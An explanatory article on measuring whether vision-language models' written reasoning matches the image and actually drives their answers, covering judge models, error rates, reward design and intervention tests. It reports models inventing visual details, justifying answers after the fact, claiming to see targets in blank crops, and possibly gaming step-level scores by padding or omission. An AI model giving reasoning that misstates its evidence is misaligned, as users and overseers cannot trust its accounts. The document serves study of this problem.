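# Matching Stated Reasoning to Visual Evidence in Vision-Language Models

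## What it means for reasoning to match an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, charts, scanned documents and screenshots. Many VLMs write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users can check its details against the image, such as a sign it mentions in the background, a number it reads off an axis or a region it points to. The chain of thought can describe something that the image does not show, or it can describe the image correctly even though the model reached its answer another way. Researchers try to measure both faults, find their causes and train models that show fewer of them.

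### From pixels to a written chain

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a small network called the merger converts these vectors into the language model's input format, and a large language model writes the text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists these parts for a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

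The encoder first cuts the image into small square patches. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and then averages neighboring patches to reduce the 4,096 patches to 256 visual tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model handles its input. For text, it is a word or part of a word, and for an image, it is a vector representing a piece of the picture.

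Each visual token in Gemma 3 therefore covers about 56 by 56 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL, the starting point for many of the models that researchers in this field train, keeps finer detail. Its patches are also 14 pixels apart, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), but its merger combines them only two by two. Each token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and the same image yields 1,024 tokens. A mug 56 pixels wide would fill one token in Gemma 3 and four in Qwen2.5-VL. This correspondence is rough because the encoder mixes information between patches, but it suggests why VLMs have trouble with small objects and fine print.

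The visual tokens then join the text in the language model's context. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors sit in that context like the vector of any other token. The model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the visual tokens, the question and the reasoning chain so far, then samples one token and appends it.

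The image thus remains available to the model from the first word of the chain to the final answer. But nothing in the procedure forces the model to use the visual tokens when it writes a sentence about the image. After "On the shelf there is a red", for example, the word "mug" may be a likely continuation from the text alone.

### Visual support and evidence dependence

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, sort the sentences of a reasoning chain into two types. A perception step presents something as visible in the image, such as "the mug on the left is red". An inference step, which they call a "reasoning step", draws a conclusion from earlier statements, such as "two and one make three". They check only perception steps against the image, since inference steps report nothing new about it. Some sentences fit both types. "So there are three red mugs on the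 shelf" completes a sum and also describes the image, so whoever labels the chain has to choose.

A perception step has visual support if the image makes it true, which anyone with the image and the text can check without access to the model. Evidence dependence is a property of the model's behavior, and it holds if removing or altering the evidence the model cites would change the answer. To test for it, a researcher has to make an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the image, a cropped part of it or the chain, and run the model again.

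Researchers use the word "faithful" for both properties, which causes a lot of confusion. Uppaal and colleagues use it to mean visual support. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, use it to mean that the written and visual parts of the reasoning causally influence the answer, and that each part contains enough information to derive the correct answer.

An invented example shows how one of the two properties can hold without the other. A shelf holds two red mugs on the left, a red bowl in the middle and one red mug on the right. The question is how many red mugs there are, and the correct answer is three. The last column of the table gives the model's new answer after someone edits the image to turn one of the objects it had counted blue.

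| Case | Chain of thought | Answer | Visual support | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chain, right answer | Two red mugs on the left, one on the right. Two and one make three. | 3 | Yes | 2 |
| False chain, right answer | Two red mugs on the left, one in the middle. Two and one make three. | 3 | No, the object in the middle is a bowl | 2 |
| True chain, wrong answer | Two red mugs on the left, a red bowl in the middle, one red mug on the right. That is four red objects, so the answer is four. | 4 | Yes | 3 |
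| True chain, answer independent of it | Two red mugs on the left, one on the right. Two and one make three. | 3 | Yes | 3 |

When the model mistakes the bowl for a mug and overlooks the mug on the right, the two errors cancel and the answer is correct, so a test that scores only answers misses both errors. An answer can still depend on a false statement in the chain. This one does, since turning the bowl blue lowers the count to two.

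The model that answers "four" describes every object correctly but counts red objects instead of red mugs. This is an error of inference, so improving the model's perception would not fix it.

The two chains that name the three mugs correctly and reach the right answer are identical word for word, so a reader cannot tell them apart. Editing the picture so that only two red mugs remain reveals the difference. In one case the model's answer changes to match the picture, and in the other the model still answers "three", perhaps because three was the usual number in similar training examples.

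Visual support is also an incomplete test because it applies only to the sentences in the chain and so misses omissions. A chain that mentioned only the two mugs on the left would contain no false perception step but would still lead to a wrong count.

### Two routes to an answer

Uppaal and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain how such cases arise. The image and the question produce internal features, the activity inside the network. These features can lead to the answer either through the written chain or directly. On the direct route, the chain is an after-the-fact justification for an answer that may come from a spurious correlation in the training data or from a language prior (what usually follows such a question in text).

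A right answer is fair evidence that the chain is true if the model used the chain to reach it, because false premises lead to correct conclusions only by luck. This inference can fail when the model answers directly, without using the chain. Suppose a model always answers directly and gets 80 of 100 questions right whatever the chains contain, and 60 of its 100 chains are true. About 48 of the 80 right answers will then come with a true chain. That is 60 percent, the same share as among all the chains, so a user who learns that an answer is right learns nothing about whether its chain is true.

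Real models presumably mix these routes in proportions that vary by question. The diagram shows which routes are possible, but not how often each occurs. Uppaal and colleagues do report that correct answers and visually supported chains correspond only weakly. They show examples of both kinds of mismatch from ThinkLite-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, which gave right answers after inventing visual details and a wrong answer after an accurate description.

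An answer that bypasses the written chain of reasoning can still depend on the image. The model's internal features may carry a correct count of the mugs straight from the image to the answer. Changing the number of mugs in the image would then change the answer, even though deleting a sentence from the chain might not. Editing the image therefore tests whether the answer depends on the object, while editing the chain tests whether it depends on the words about the object.

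### Two senses of "calibrate"

Researchers working on this problem often talk about calibrating a model, which can mean two things. One is adjusting what the model writes so that the image supports its perception steps. The other, from statistics, is making the model's stated confidence match its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To compute it, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

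In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) train VLMs to state two confidences, one for the description of the image and one for the reasoning that follows. They combine the two with the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. For example, a visual confidence of 0.9 and a reasoning confidence of 0.3 give 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6. On the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, the smaller of the two they trained, the average calibration error over thirteen benchmarks fell from 0.421 to 0.098.

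Low calibration error does not show that a model's stated confidence tracks its chain of reasoning. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and always states a confidence of 70 percent has no calibration error, but its confidence cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar problem. They replaced the description of the image inside a chain with a different one, left the rest alone and compared the model's stated confidence before and after. In the original four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, about 40 percent of these swaps left the distribution of confidence nearly unchanged. In the version that Xiao and colleagues had trained for better calibration, 82 to 90 percent did. After that training, confidence matched accuracy more closely overall but responded less to the text that was supposed to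 justify it.

Statistical calibration is useful when a person must decide whether to trust an answer, but it does not replace checking the stated reasoning against the image.

### Boxes, overlap and judge models

Some models also cite the region they describe, usually with a bounding box, a rectangle given by the coordinates of two opposite corners. Qwen3-VL writes these coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 along each side of the image, whatever its size.

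The standard measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the red mug on the right occupies the box from (700, 400) to (900, 700), which has an area of 200 × 300 = 60,000. The model cites the box from (750, 450) to (950, 700), which has an area of 200 × 250 = 50,000. The boxes share an area of 150 × 250 = 37,500 and together cover 60,000 + 50,000 − 37,500 = 72,500, so the IoU is 37,500 / 72,500, or about 0.52.

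A model cannot score well by citing the whole image. A box around the whole image contains the mug, but its IoU with the mug's box is only 60,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.06. The IoU is even lower for smaller targets. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents TreeBench, a set of 405 questions with boxes for the relevant objects, which take up 3.05 percent of the image on average.

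Wang and colleagues use IoU to check whether a model has found the right region. Liu and colleagues use it to make sure that a replacement region is wrong. They randomly shift and rescale the original box until the new box's IoU with the original falls below a threshold such as 0.1. Neither use shows whether an answer depends on the region, because IoU measures only how much two boxes overlap. A model can cite the correct box and still base its answer on something else.

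Sentences are harder to score than bounding boxes, so many studies use a second model, called a judge, to label or score the first model's output. In Uppaal and colleagues' procedure, the judge first writes a detailed description of the image. It then splits the reasoning chain into steps, labels each step as perception or reasoning, and marks each perception step as faithful to the image or not. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of perception steps marked unfaithful. However, the judge is itself a VLM and can misread the same image. Uppaal and colleagues found that their judges agreed with human annotators more closely on whether a step was perception or reasoning than on whether it was faithful.

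### How training rewards an answer

Much of the training in this field relies on reinforcement learning: the model produces complete responses, a program or a judge model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A single complete response is a rollout. The most common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same question, gives each a reward r and converts the rewards into advantages:

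Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here *std* is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula with the group size as the divisor. Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage.

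If the four mug cases are four rollouts for one question, with a reward of 1 for the answer "three" and 0 for anything else, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The three rollouts with the right answer each receive an advantage of about +0.58, and the one that answered "four" receives about −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the sentence that misidentified a bowl as a mug as strongly as it reinforces the accurate descriptions. It also penalizes every sentence in the rollout that answered "four", even though that rollout described the shelf correctly and went wrong only at the end.

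If we add half a point for any chain whose perception steps are all true, the rewards become 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and the advantages become about +0.90, −0.30, −1.51 and +0.90. The false chain no longer has a positive advantage. But the two chains with identical text still earn the same reward, even though the answer depends on only one of them. Rewarding visual support cannot distinguish these two chains, so a reward that does would have to use some form of intervention.

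The method also needs rewards to vary within the group. *RePO* (2025) points out that if all rollouts earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the question contributes no signal. This happens with questions that are too easy or too hard for the model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), one of the best-known uses of GRPO, trained a text-only reasoning model with rewards for correct final answers and for keeping to the required format. It deliberately placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning, because the developers suspected that patterns prescribed by humans would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in their experience, such models invite reward hacking, in which training finds outputs that score well without doing the job. The alternative is a process reward model, which is trained to score each reasoning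 step instead of only the final answer. The trade-off looks different for images than for mathematics, because a wrong step in a proof often spoils the result, whereas a VLM can misdescribe half the picture and still pick the right option from a list of four.

### Thinking with images

The models described so far receive the image once, before the chain of thought begins. Other models obtain further views while they reason. This approach takes its popular name from *Thinking with images*, OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of o3 and o4-mini (both since deprecated). These models could crop, zoom in on and rotate a user's image while reasoning. Cropping is the most widely studied of these operations. If the software enlarges the crop before encoding it, a small object that previously shared a visual token with its surroundings fills many tokens.

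A crop request is a piece of text that the model writes in a fixed format. In *Look Less, Reason More* (2025), the model names a cropping function and supplies the number of the image and four coordinates between 0 and 1. For the mug on the right these would be 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. A program outside the model cuts out the region, the encoder turns it into new visual tokens, and these join the context after the text written so far. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, write the resulting record as a sequence of reasoning text z and crops v that ends in an answer ŷ:

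τ = (z₁, v₁, …, z_K, v_K, z_K₊₁, ŷ)

With K = 0, the model answers without any crop. The whole image usually stays in the context, so the model can base its answer on that instead of on the crops. Other models cite regions without receiving crops of them. Wang and colleagues' TreeVGR, for example, writes its boxes only as text.

Developers have used different methods to teach models to crop images. *DeepEyes* (2025) describes a model that learned to crop through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning to imitate. The Qwen Team trained a model on about 10,000 simple examples, used it to generate about 120,000 more, and trained Qwen3-VL on data of this kind before applying reinforcement learning. One of the rewards came from a judge model that checked whether the response interpreted the crop correctly. In early experiments, the models made only one crop request,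 whatever the task, which was enough to earn the rewards. The team had to add another reward based on how many requests a task seemed to need.

Crops are appealing largely because they make the model's evidence visible. But both questions about the red mugs still apply. Does the text written after a crop describe what the crop shows, and would a different crop have led to a different answer? Zhao and colleagues note that a model can zoom in on the wrong place and still behave faithfully if it then reports what is there. They also give an example of unfaithful behavior. DeepEyes and a similar model, PixelReasoner, correctly answered a question about a detail that turned out to be Mickey Mouse. When the researchers replaced the crop with a random part of the image, and then with a plain black square, both models still wrote that they could see the target in it.

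## Scoring each step against the image

Checking thousands of chains of thought against images by hand is impractical, so Uppaal and colleagues use a judge model. It describes the image, splits the chain into sentences, labels each as perception or inference, and checks the perception sentences against the image. A single prompt covers all four tasks. The method needs only the image, the question and the chain, with no training or reference answers. The judge writes the description first and keeps it in context so that the later labels depend more on this image and less on what such images usually contain.

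The prompt instructs the judge not to grade the final answer and defines an unfaithful sentence as one that misrepresents or contradicts the image. It has no label for a claim that the image can neither confirm nor refute, such as "the mug is empty" when the image shows the mug from the side.

The number of errors counted depends on the judge's instructions. Uppaal and colleagues use a second prompt to select sentences for the model to rewrite, and this one tells the judge to ignore small errors that are irrelevant to the question. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026) uses a prompt that has the judge disregard all intermediate steps and accept an answer with several explanations if one of them matches the reference.

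### The unfaithful perception rate

The unfaithful perception rate (UPR) is the number of perception sentences labeled unfaithful divided by the total number of perception sentences. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to determine which of two solutions, drawn side by side, contains more solute. The chain has four sentences, which state that the particles need comparing, that Solution A has five, that Solution B has four, and that the answer is A. The second and third are perception sentences, and the completed annotation sheet marks one of them as false, so the chain's UPR is 1/2, or 50 percent.

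Uppaal and colleagues compute the rate over a whole dataset, so long chains affect it more than short ones. If a second chain has eight perception sentences, all true, the two chains together have a UPR of 1/10, or 10 percent, whereas the average of their separate rates would be 25 percent.

The rate also depends on how many claims a model puts in each sentence. If a model makes six claims about a picture and one is false, the UPR is 17 percent when each claim has its own sentence, but 50 percent when the claims are split evenly between two sentences. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026), a study of models that decide whether a meme is harmful, avoids this by splitting each descriptive passage into single facts about objects, relations, colors, counts and other attributes. A second model then answers yes or no for each fact. A separate judge, which receives no image and must assume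 every stated fact is true, decides whether those facts support the verdict. This last check covers the inference steps, which the UPR leaves out.

ThinkLite-VL, the model that Uppaal and colleagues studied most closely, had a UPR of 8.4 percent and an accuracy of 35.0 percent on the MMVP benchmark, 13.4 and 78.7 percent on the perception questions of MMEvalPro, and 22.0 and 55.3 percent on HallusionBench. MMVP therefore had both the lowest rate of false perception sentences and the lowest accuracy. The researchers compared four models on MMVP, all trained from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL. OpenVLThinker had the highest UPR (11.8 percent) and the highest accuracy (50.7 percent), while MM-Eureka had the lowest of each (6.9 and 30.7 percent). Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but ranking these by accuracy would have been a poor guide to which one describes images most truthfully.

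### Checking the judge against people

All these rates come from Claude 4 Sonnet, the judge that came closest to human annotators. For that comparison, Uppaal and colleagues had ThinkLite-VL answer 300 questions from MMEvalPro, 100 from each of the three older benchmarks it combines (MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista). Two of the paper's authors then annotated the reasoning chains. The chains averaged 5.7 sentences, of which one annotator counted 3.2 as perception sentences and the other 3.4. Each found about 0.6 false perception sentences per chain.

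The table gives the agreement between each judge and the annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Visual support | Sentence type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The three stronger judges recognize a perception sentence about as well as people do, but they are much less reliable at judging whether it is true. Agreement on whether the image supports a sentence also varied by dataset. For Claude 4 Sonnet, it was 0.73 on MathVista but only 0.56 on ScienceQA. For MMMU, the paper gives 0.82 in one table and 0.70 in another.

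Having the judge describe the image first raised its agreement on support from 0.66 to 0.69. When the prompt also asked for a rationale for each label, agreement on support fell to 0.65 and agreement on sentence type fell from 0.93 to 0.91. Uppaal and colleagues suspect that the longer task drew the judge's attention away from labeling. The tables give no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise, but they suggest that asking for rationales does not reliably improve a judge's labels.

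For each chain, the annotators recorded only the number of perception sentences and the number of unfaithful ones. If the judge rejects the second sentence of a chain and a person rejects the third, both counts are 1 and the study treats them as agreeing. The figure of 0.69 therefore measures agreement on how many errors a chain contains, and agreement on which sentences are wrong could be lower.

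### What an agreement of 0.69 means

The agreement measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it by treating every measurement as a sum:

x = μ + r + c + v

Applied to the chains, x is the number of false sentences that one rater counts in one chain, and μ is the average over all chains. The term r is the amount by which this chain really differs from the average, c is the rater's constant tendency to count high or low, and v is random error. The version that Uppaal and colleagues use, ICC(3,1), compares the variance of r with the variance of v:

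ICC(3,1) = var(r) / (var(r) + var(v))

At 0.69, the variance of the random error is 0.31/0.69, or about 45 percent, of the variance of the real differences between chains. The standard deviation of the error is therefore about two thirds that of the differences the judge is supposed to detect.

The constant tendency c does not appear in this formula, so a judge that counted exactly one false sentence too many in every chain would still have a perfect ICC of 1. If the true average were 0.6 false sentences per chain, that judge would count 1.6, inflating the UPR to more than two and a half times its true value. The human check therefore supports using the judge to tell worse chains from better ones, but it provides little evidence about whether a reported UPR of 8 percent should be 5 or 12.

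Uppaal and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as acceptable, citing a guideline from clinical research, Koo and Li's (2016) *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. But Koo and Li write that no standard value for acceptable reliability exists. They call 0.5 to 0.75 "moderate" and advise readers to go by the confidence interval. They also note that the ICC drops when the samples differ little from each other, which may partly explain the 0.69, since many chains contain no false sentences. The opposite effect probably raises the 0.93 for sentence type, because chains ranged up to 17 sentences and judges will count more perception sentences in a long chain than in a short one.

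A small difference in UPR between two models may be due to chance. Suppose each model has written 1,000 perception sentences, and the judge's labels give a UPR of 8 percent for one and 6 percent for the other. Even if every label were correct, the 2-point difference would have a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way, because of chance in which questions were chosen.

Errors by the judge come on top. If the judge catches a share s of the false sentences and wrongly rejects a share f of the true ones, a model with a true rate p gets a measured rate of

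s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 0.7 and f = 0.03, for example, true rates of 10 and 5 percent are measured as 9.7 and about 6.4 percent, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.4. This is tolerable because the two models stay in the same order. It is worse if the judge's error rates differ between the models, perhaps because one writes more vaguely. If f is 0.05 for one model and 0.03 for the other, two models with the same true rate of 5 percent appear 1.9 points apart, and testing more questions will not close that gap. Uppaal and colleagues had people annotate the chains of only one model, so their check cannot rule this out. A claim that rests on a difference of two or three points needs a hand-labeled sample from both models.

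### Judges that share a mistake

A judge is most useful when it and the model it scores make mistakes on different images. If both mistake a red bowl for a mug, the judge will mark the model's false statement as true.

The judge can also see the image correctly and still accept a false description of it. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes this failure from misperception by asking the judge directly about the image. If the judge answers wrongly, it misperceived the image. If it answers correctly but still rewards a response that contradicts its answer, it relied on the plausible text instead. The judges tested reliably rejected a response only when both its reasoning and its visual details had been corrupted. They were less reliable when a false detail appeared in an otherwise sensible argument, which is the kind of error step scoring should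 catch.

Such errors lower the UPR. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's judgments with people's on whether a model's output was based on the image, a caption or neither. They agreed on 88 of 100 cases, but when people chose neither, GPT-5.4-mini often chose the image or the caption.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli, from text-only tasks, that nine judges carried about as much independent information as two. Judges can also agree with each other for reasons that people do not share. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), VLM judges and people compared pairs of generated images for how strongly each expressed a value. The judges agreed with each other on 74 percent of the comparisons, and the people agreed with each other on 54 percent.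 But in 30 of 60 pairs, a majority of people called the two images about the same, while a majority of judges did so in only 5. Judging values is more subjective than counting mugs, so the gap between judges and people is probably wider than it would be for perception sentences.

Recent judges do better on simpler visual questions. *VRIQ* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to decide whether a model had correctly described a visual puzzle, including its objects, layout and answer options. GPT-5.2's labels matched human labels on 92.8 percent of 1,045 descriptions by five models. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86. Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another company, labeled descriptions without seeing GPT-5.2's verdicts and agreed with it on 97.4 percent, which makes a bias toward one company's models less likely. But the two judges agreed with each other more often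 than GPT-5.2 agreed with people, so a second judge can't replace a sample labeled by humans.

### Pictures with known differences

Claims about an image are easier to check when researchers already know what is in it. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) edited photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and asked models what had changed between each original and its edited version. They recolored, removed or moved one or more objects in each photograph, and a program filled any gap with matching background. Annotators then discarded pairs with visible flaws and wrote down the differences in the rest. Of the 3,000 pairs, 2,000 have a single difference and 1,000 have two to five.

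The format makes answers difficult to guess from text. A model may infer from captions it has seen that a shelf holds mugs, but not that one of the mugs has turned blue between two photographs.

For pairs with one difference, the model answers "Are the two pictures the same?" and "Are the two pictures different?" separately. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself. GPT-4o did so on 5.0 percent of the easy pairs and 22.8 percent of the hard ones, which show more objects and smaller changes. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 16.5 to 37.5 percent. Lv and colleagues suggest that models that cannot detect the difference tend to agree with whatever the question implies.

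A model can have a low contradiction rate because it misses differences. Every pair contains a difference, so a model that always answered "the same" would be wrong every time without contradicting itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came closer to this on hard pairs than on easy ones. The share of pairs it called the same rose from 76.0 percent on easy pairs to 90.1 percent on hard ones, while its contradiction rate fell from 23.0 to 12.2 percent.

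The pairs with several differences test the written explanation. The model first says how many differences there are. The next prompt repeats the model's own number as a fact, for example "There are two differences in the picture", and asks the model to find them. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compares each claimed difference with the annotators' list. The score, called difference reasoning faithfulness (DRF), is the share of claims that match a real difference:

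DRF = claims that match a real difference / all claims

A model that reports five differences, three of them real, scores 0.6. Because the judge has the correct list, judging is easier than in Uppaal and colleagues' method, where the judge has only the image. However, the test covers only one, rather artificial task.

The table shows six of the twelve models that Lv and colleagues tested, with all scores in percent.

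| Model | Detects a difference | Gives the exact number | DRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 92.5 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.1 | 62.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.0 | 62.2 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7 | 57.3 | 40.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.8 | 65.0 | 29.5 |

GLM-4.5V, an open model, was the best of the twelve on both detection and DRF. It detected a difference in 92.5 percent of cases, but only 58.3 percent of the differences it described were real. Lv and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but lying" and look for its causes inside the network. The scores alone do not justify such a strong phrase. Detection requires detecting only one of up to five changes, whereas DRF requires every claim to be right. A model that detected one change clearly and guessed at the others would show the same gap without misreporting anything it detected. The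 second prompt encourages guessing by holding the model to the number it gave earlier.

Despite its name, DRF is a measure of visual support. It shows whether the described differences exist, not whether the model relied on them.

The paper uses "CR" for a contradiction rate in one table, where lower is better, and for a consistency ratio in another, where higher is better, so confusing the two would reverse the ranking of the models. The main results table gives GLM-4.5V the highest CR, 87.7, but its caption does not define the term. The figure must be a consistency ratio, because the same table's CR for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 38.2, also appears in the table on consistency.

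The detection score also has two definitions. The main text describes it as the rate at which a model notices that any difference exists, while a formula in the appendix gives credit for counts close to the right number. An exact count earns full marks under that formula, so the detection score could never be lower than the score for exact counts. It is lower for five of the twelve models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B (42.8 against 65.0), so the definition in the main text is more likely to be the one used.

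### Results for frontier models

No published study appears to report the UPR, or a comparable score for each perception step, for the frontier models of late 2026. Uppaal and colleagues scored only seven-billion-parameter models, and most of the models in Lv and colleagues' comparison date from 2024 and 2025.

*VRIQ* and *See2Think* (2026) come closest, but they measure something else. *VRIQ* covers Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but gives only one verdict per description. *See2Think* has a judge score how GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B use the intermediate images in their reasoning. Two people reviewed the judge's verdicts on 240 responses. Depending on the score, they found 70 to 80 percent of the verdicts reasonable and over 92 percent at least partly reasonable. However, they reviewed existing verdicts, which is a less strict test than labeling the responses from scratch.

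One obstacle is getting the full reasoning text. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a hand audit of 65 reasoning traces. The researchers had the full text for open models, but the APIs they used for GPT-5 and two Gemini models did not return the reasoning, so they copied summaries from the chat interfaces instead. A UPR computed from such a summary may differ from that of the original chain, which may contain false sentences that the summary drops or true ones that it garbles.

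### Omissions and unused steps

A model can lower its UPR without perceiving the image more accurately. If one of four perception sentences is false, the rate is 25 percent, and adding four safe sentences such as "the image shows a shelf" halves it to 12.5 percent. Omitting doubtful claims can also lower the rate. DRF has the same weakness. A model that reports only one of five real differences gets a perfect 1, and so does a model that reports the same real difference twice, because the formula checks each claim separately.

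Omissions are common. On the pairs with several differences, GLM-4.5V named only 57.2 percent of the object categories that had changed, although 88.9 percent of those it named were correct. *SpatiaLQA* (2026), which tests whether models can list the steps of a task, found that they tend to skip uncertain steps. GPT-5, the best model tested, listed 3.1 steps on average, while the annotators listed 4.2.

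To penalize omissions, a researcher needs a list of what the chain should contain. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) provides one for science and mathematics problems. Its human experts compared each chain with a reference solution of N steps and counted how many steps, m, the chain covered correctly and in order before the first gap. The score is m/N, so a chain that skips the second of four steps gets 1/4 even if the rest is correct. This can penalize a valid solution that differs from the reference, so the experts used the best match where a problem had several reference solutions. Researchers can also look for omissions without a full reference solution by scoring whether the cited evidence is sufficient to answer the question.

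None of these scores shows whether the model used the step to reach its answer. In the example with the two solutions, a judge can count the particles and find that one of the model's two numbers is wrong, but it cannot tell whether the model compared those numbers to get "A" or chose "A" from the drawing and then filled in numbers to match.

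## Testing whether the answer depends on the cited evidence

Suppose someone asks a model what color the stop sign is in a street photo, and the model answers "red" with a tight box around the sign. The citation is correct, but the answer may not depend on it. Stop signs are nearly always red, so the model could have given the same answer without the photo. Or the photo may show a second stop sign, and the model could have read the color from that one. In either case, a judge model would accept the box, and its IoU score would be high.

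Only an intervention can show whether a model that answers "red" read the color from the sign or assumed the usual color, and the result depends on what the researcher changes. If a black rectangle covers the sign, a model that did read the color from it may fall back on the usual color and still answer "red". Painting the sign blue is a better test because a model that uses the sign should now answer "blue". Covering is easier to automate than repainting, but it can miss that the model used the sign.

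### Corrupting the text or the crops

Models that crop images leave two kinds of evidence for researchers to alter, the written steps and the crops. Liu and colleagues altered one while keeping the other, and called the results the textual effect (TE) and the visual effect (VE):

TE = E[A | do(T), V] − E[A | T, V]

VE = E[A | do(V), T] − E[A | V, T]

T stands for the written steps, V for the crops and do( ) for the researchers' change. A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over all questions. Each effect is therefore the accuracy after the change minus the accuracy before it.

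The researchers corrupted the text by having GPT-4o insert one mistake. For example, if the question asked whether an umbrella was green or black and the model had written that it was green, GPT-4o changed every "green" to "black" and left the other words alone. They corrupted the crops by replacing them with regions from the wrong part of the image. The model gave its final answer after the altered chain.

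DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner were tested on V* Bench, which asks about small objects in large photographs, and on HR-Bench, whose images have 4K to 8K resolution. The table gives accuracy in percent and changes in percentage points, only for questions on which the model cropped the image.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Text corrupted | Crops swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* Bench | 89.00 | −13.09 | −1.05 |
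| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | 76.25 | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | 70.75 | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | 87.43 | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | 76.06 | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | 73.72 | −3.16 | −0.55 |

V* Bench has only 191 questions, so DeepEyes' loss of 1.05 points amounts to two questions, and its loss of 13.09 points to 25. McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce such a difference when the same questions appear under both conditions. It ignores every question whose outcome stayed the same and uses two counts. One is the number of answers that went from right to wrong (a), and the other is the number that went from wrong to right (b). If the corruption had no systematic effect, a and b should be about equal. The test statistic is

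χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

and values above 3.84 correspond to a p-value below 0.05. With few changed answers, researchers can compute the p-value exactly, as if each change were a coin toss.

Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.6875 for DeepEyes' swapped crops. With a net loss of two questions, the exact test gives that value only if four answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, since six coin tosses split at least that unevenly 68.75 percent of the time. Swapping the crops therefore changed the correctness of only six of 191 answers, so the small net loss does not hide many changes that cancel out. For the corrupted text, the p-value is 0.0001.

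The crops may still have an effect despite the high p-value. With six changed answers among 191, the margin of error is about ±2.5 points, so the true loss could be as large as 3.5 points. That is still far less than the loss from corrupting the text. Two other ways of corrupting the crops gave similar results. Replacing them with random noise and covering the target inside them each lowered DeepEyes's score by 0.52 points, or one question.

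### The original image stays in view

A small visual effect means that DeepEyes did not need the right crop at that point to produce its final answer. The answer may still depend on the image, because a model that finds the umbrella in the full photograph can answer correctly whatever the crop shows. The crop may also have helped the model write its text. That text stays the same in the experiment, so if an earlier sentence describes what the correct crop showed, the model can take its answer from that sentence.

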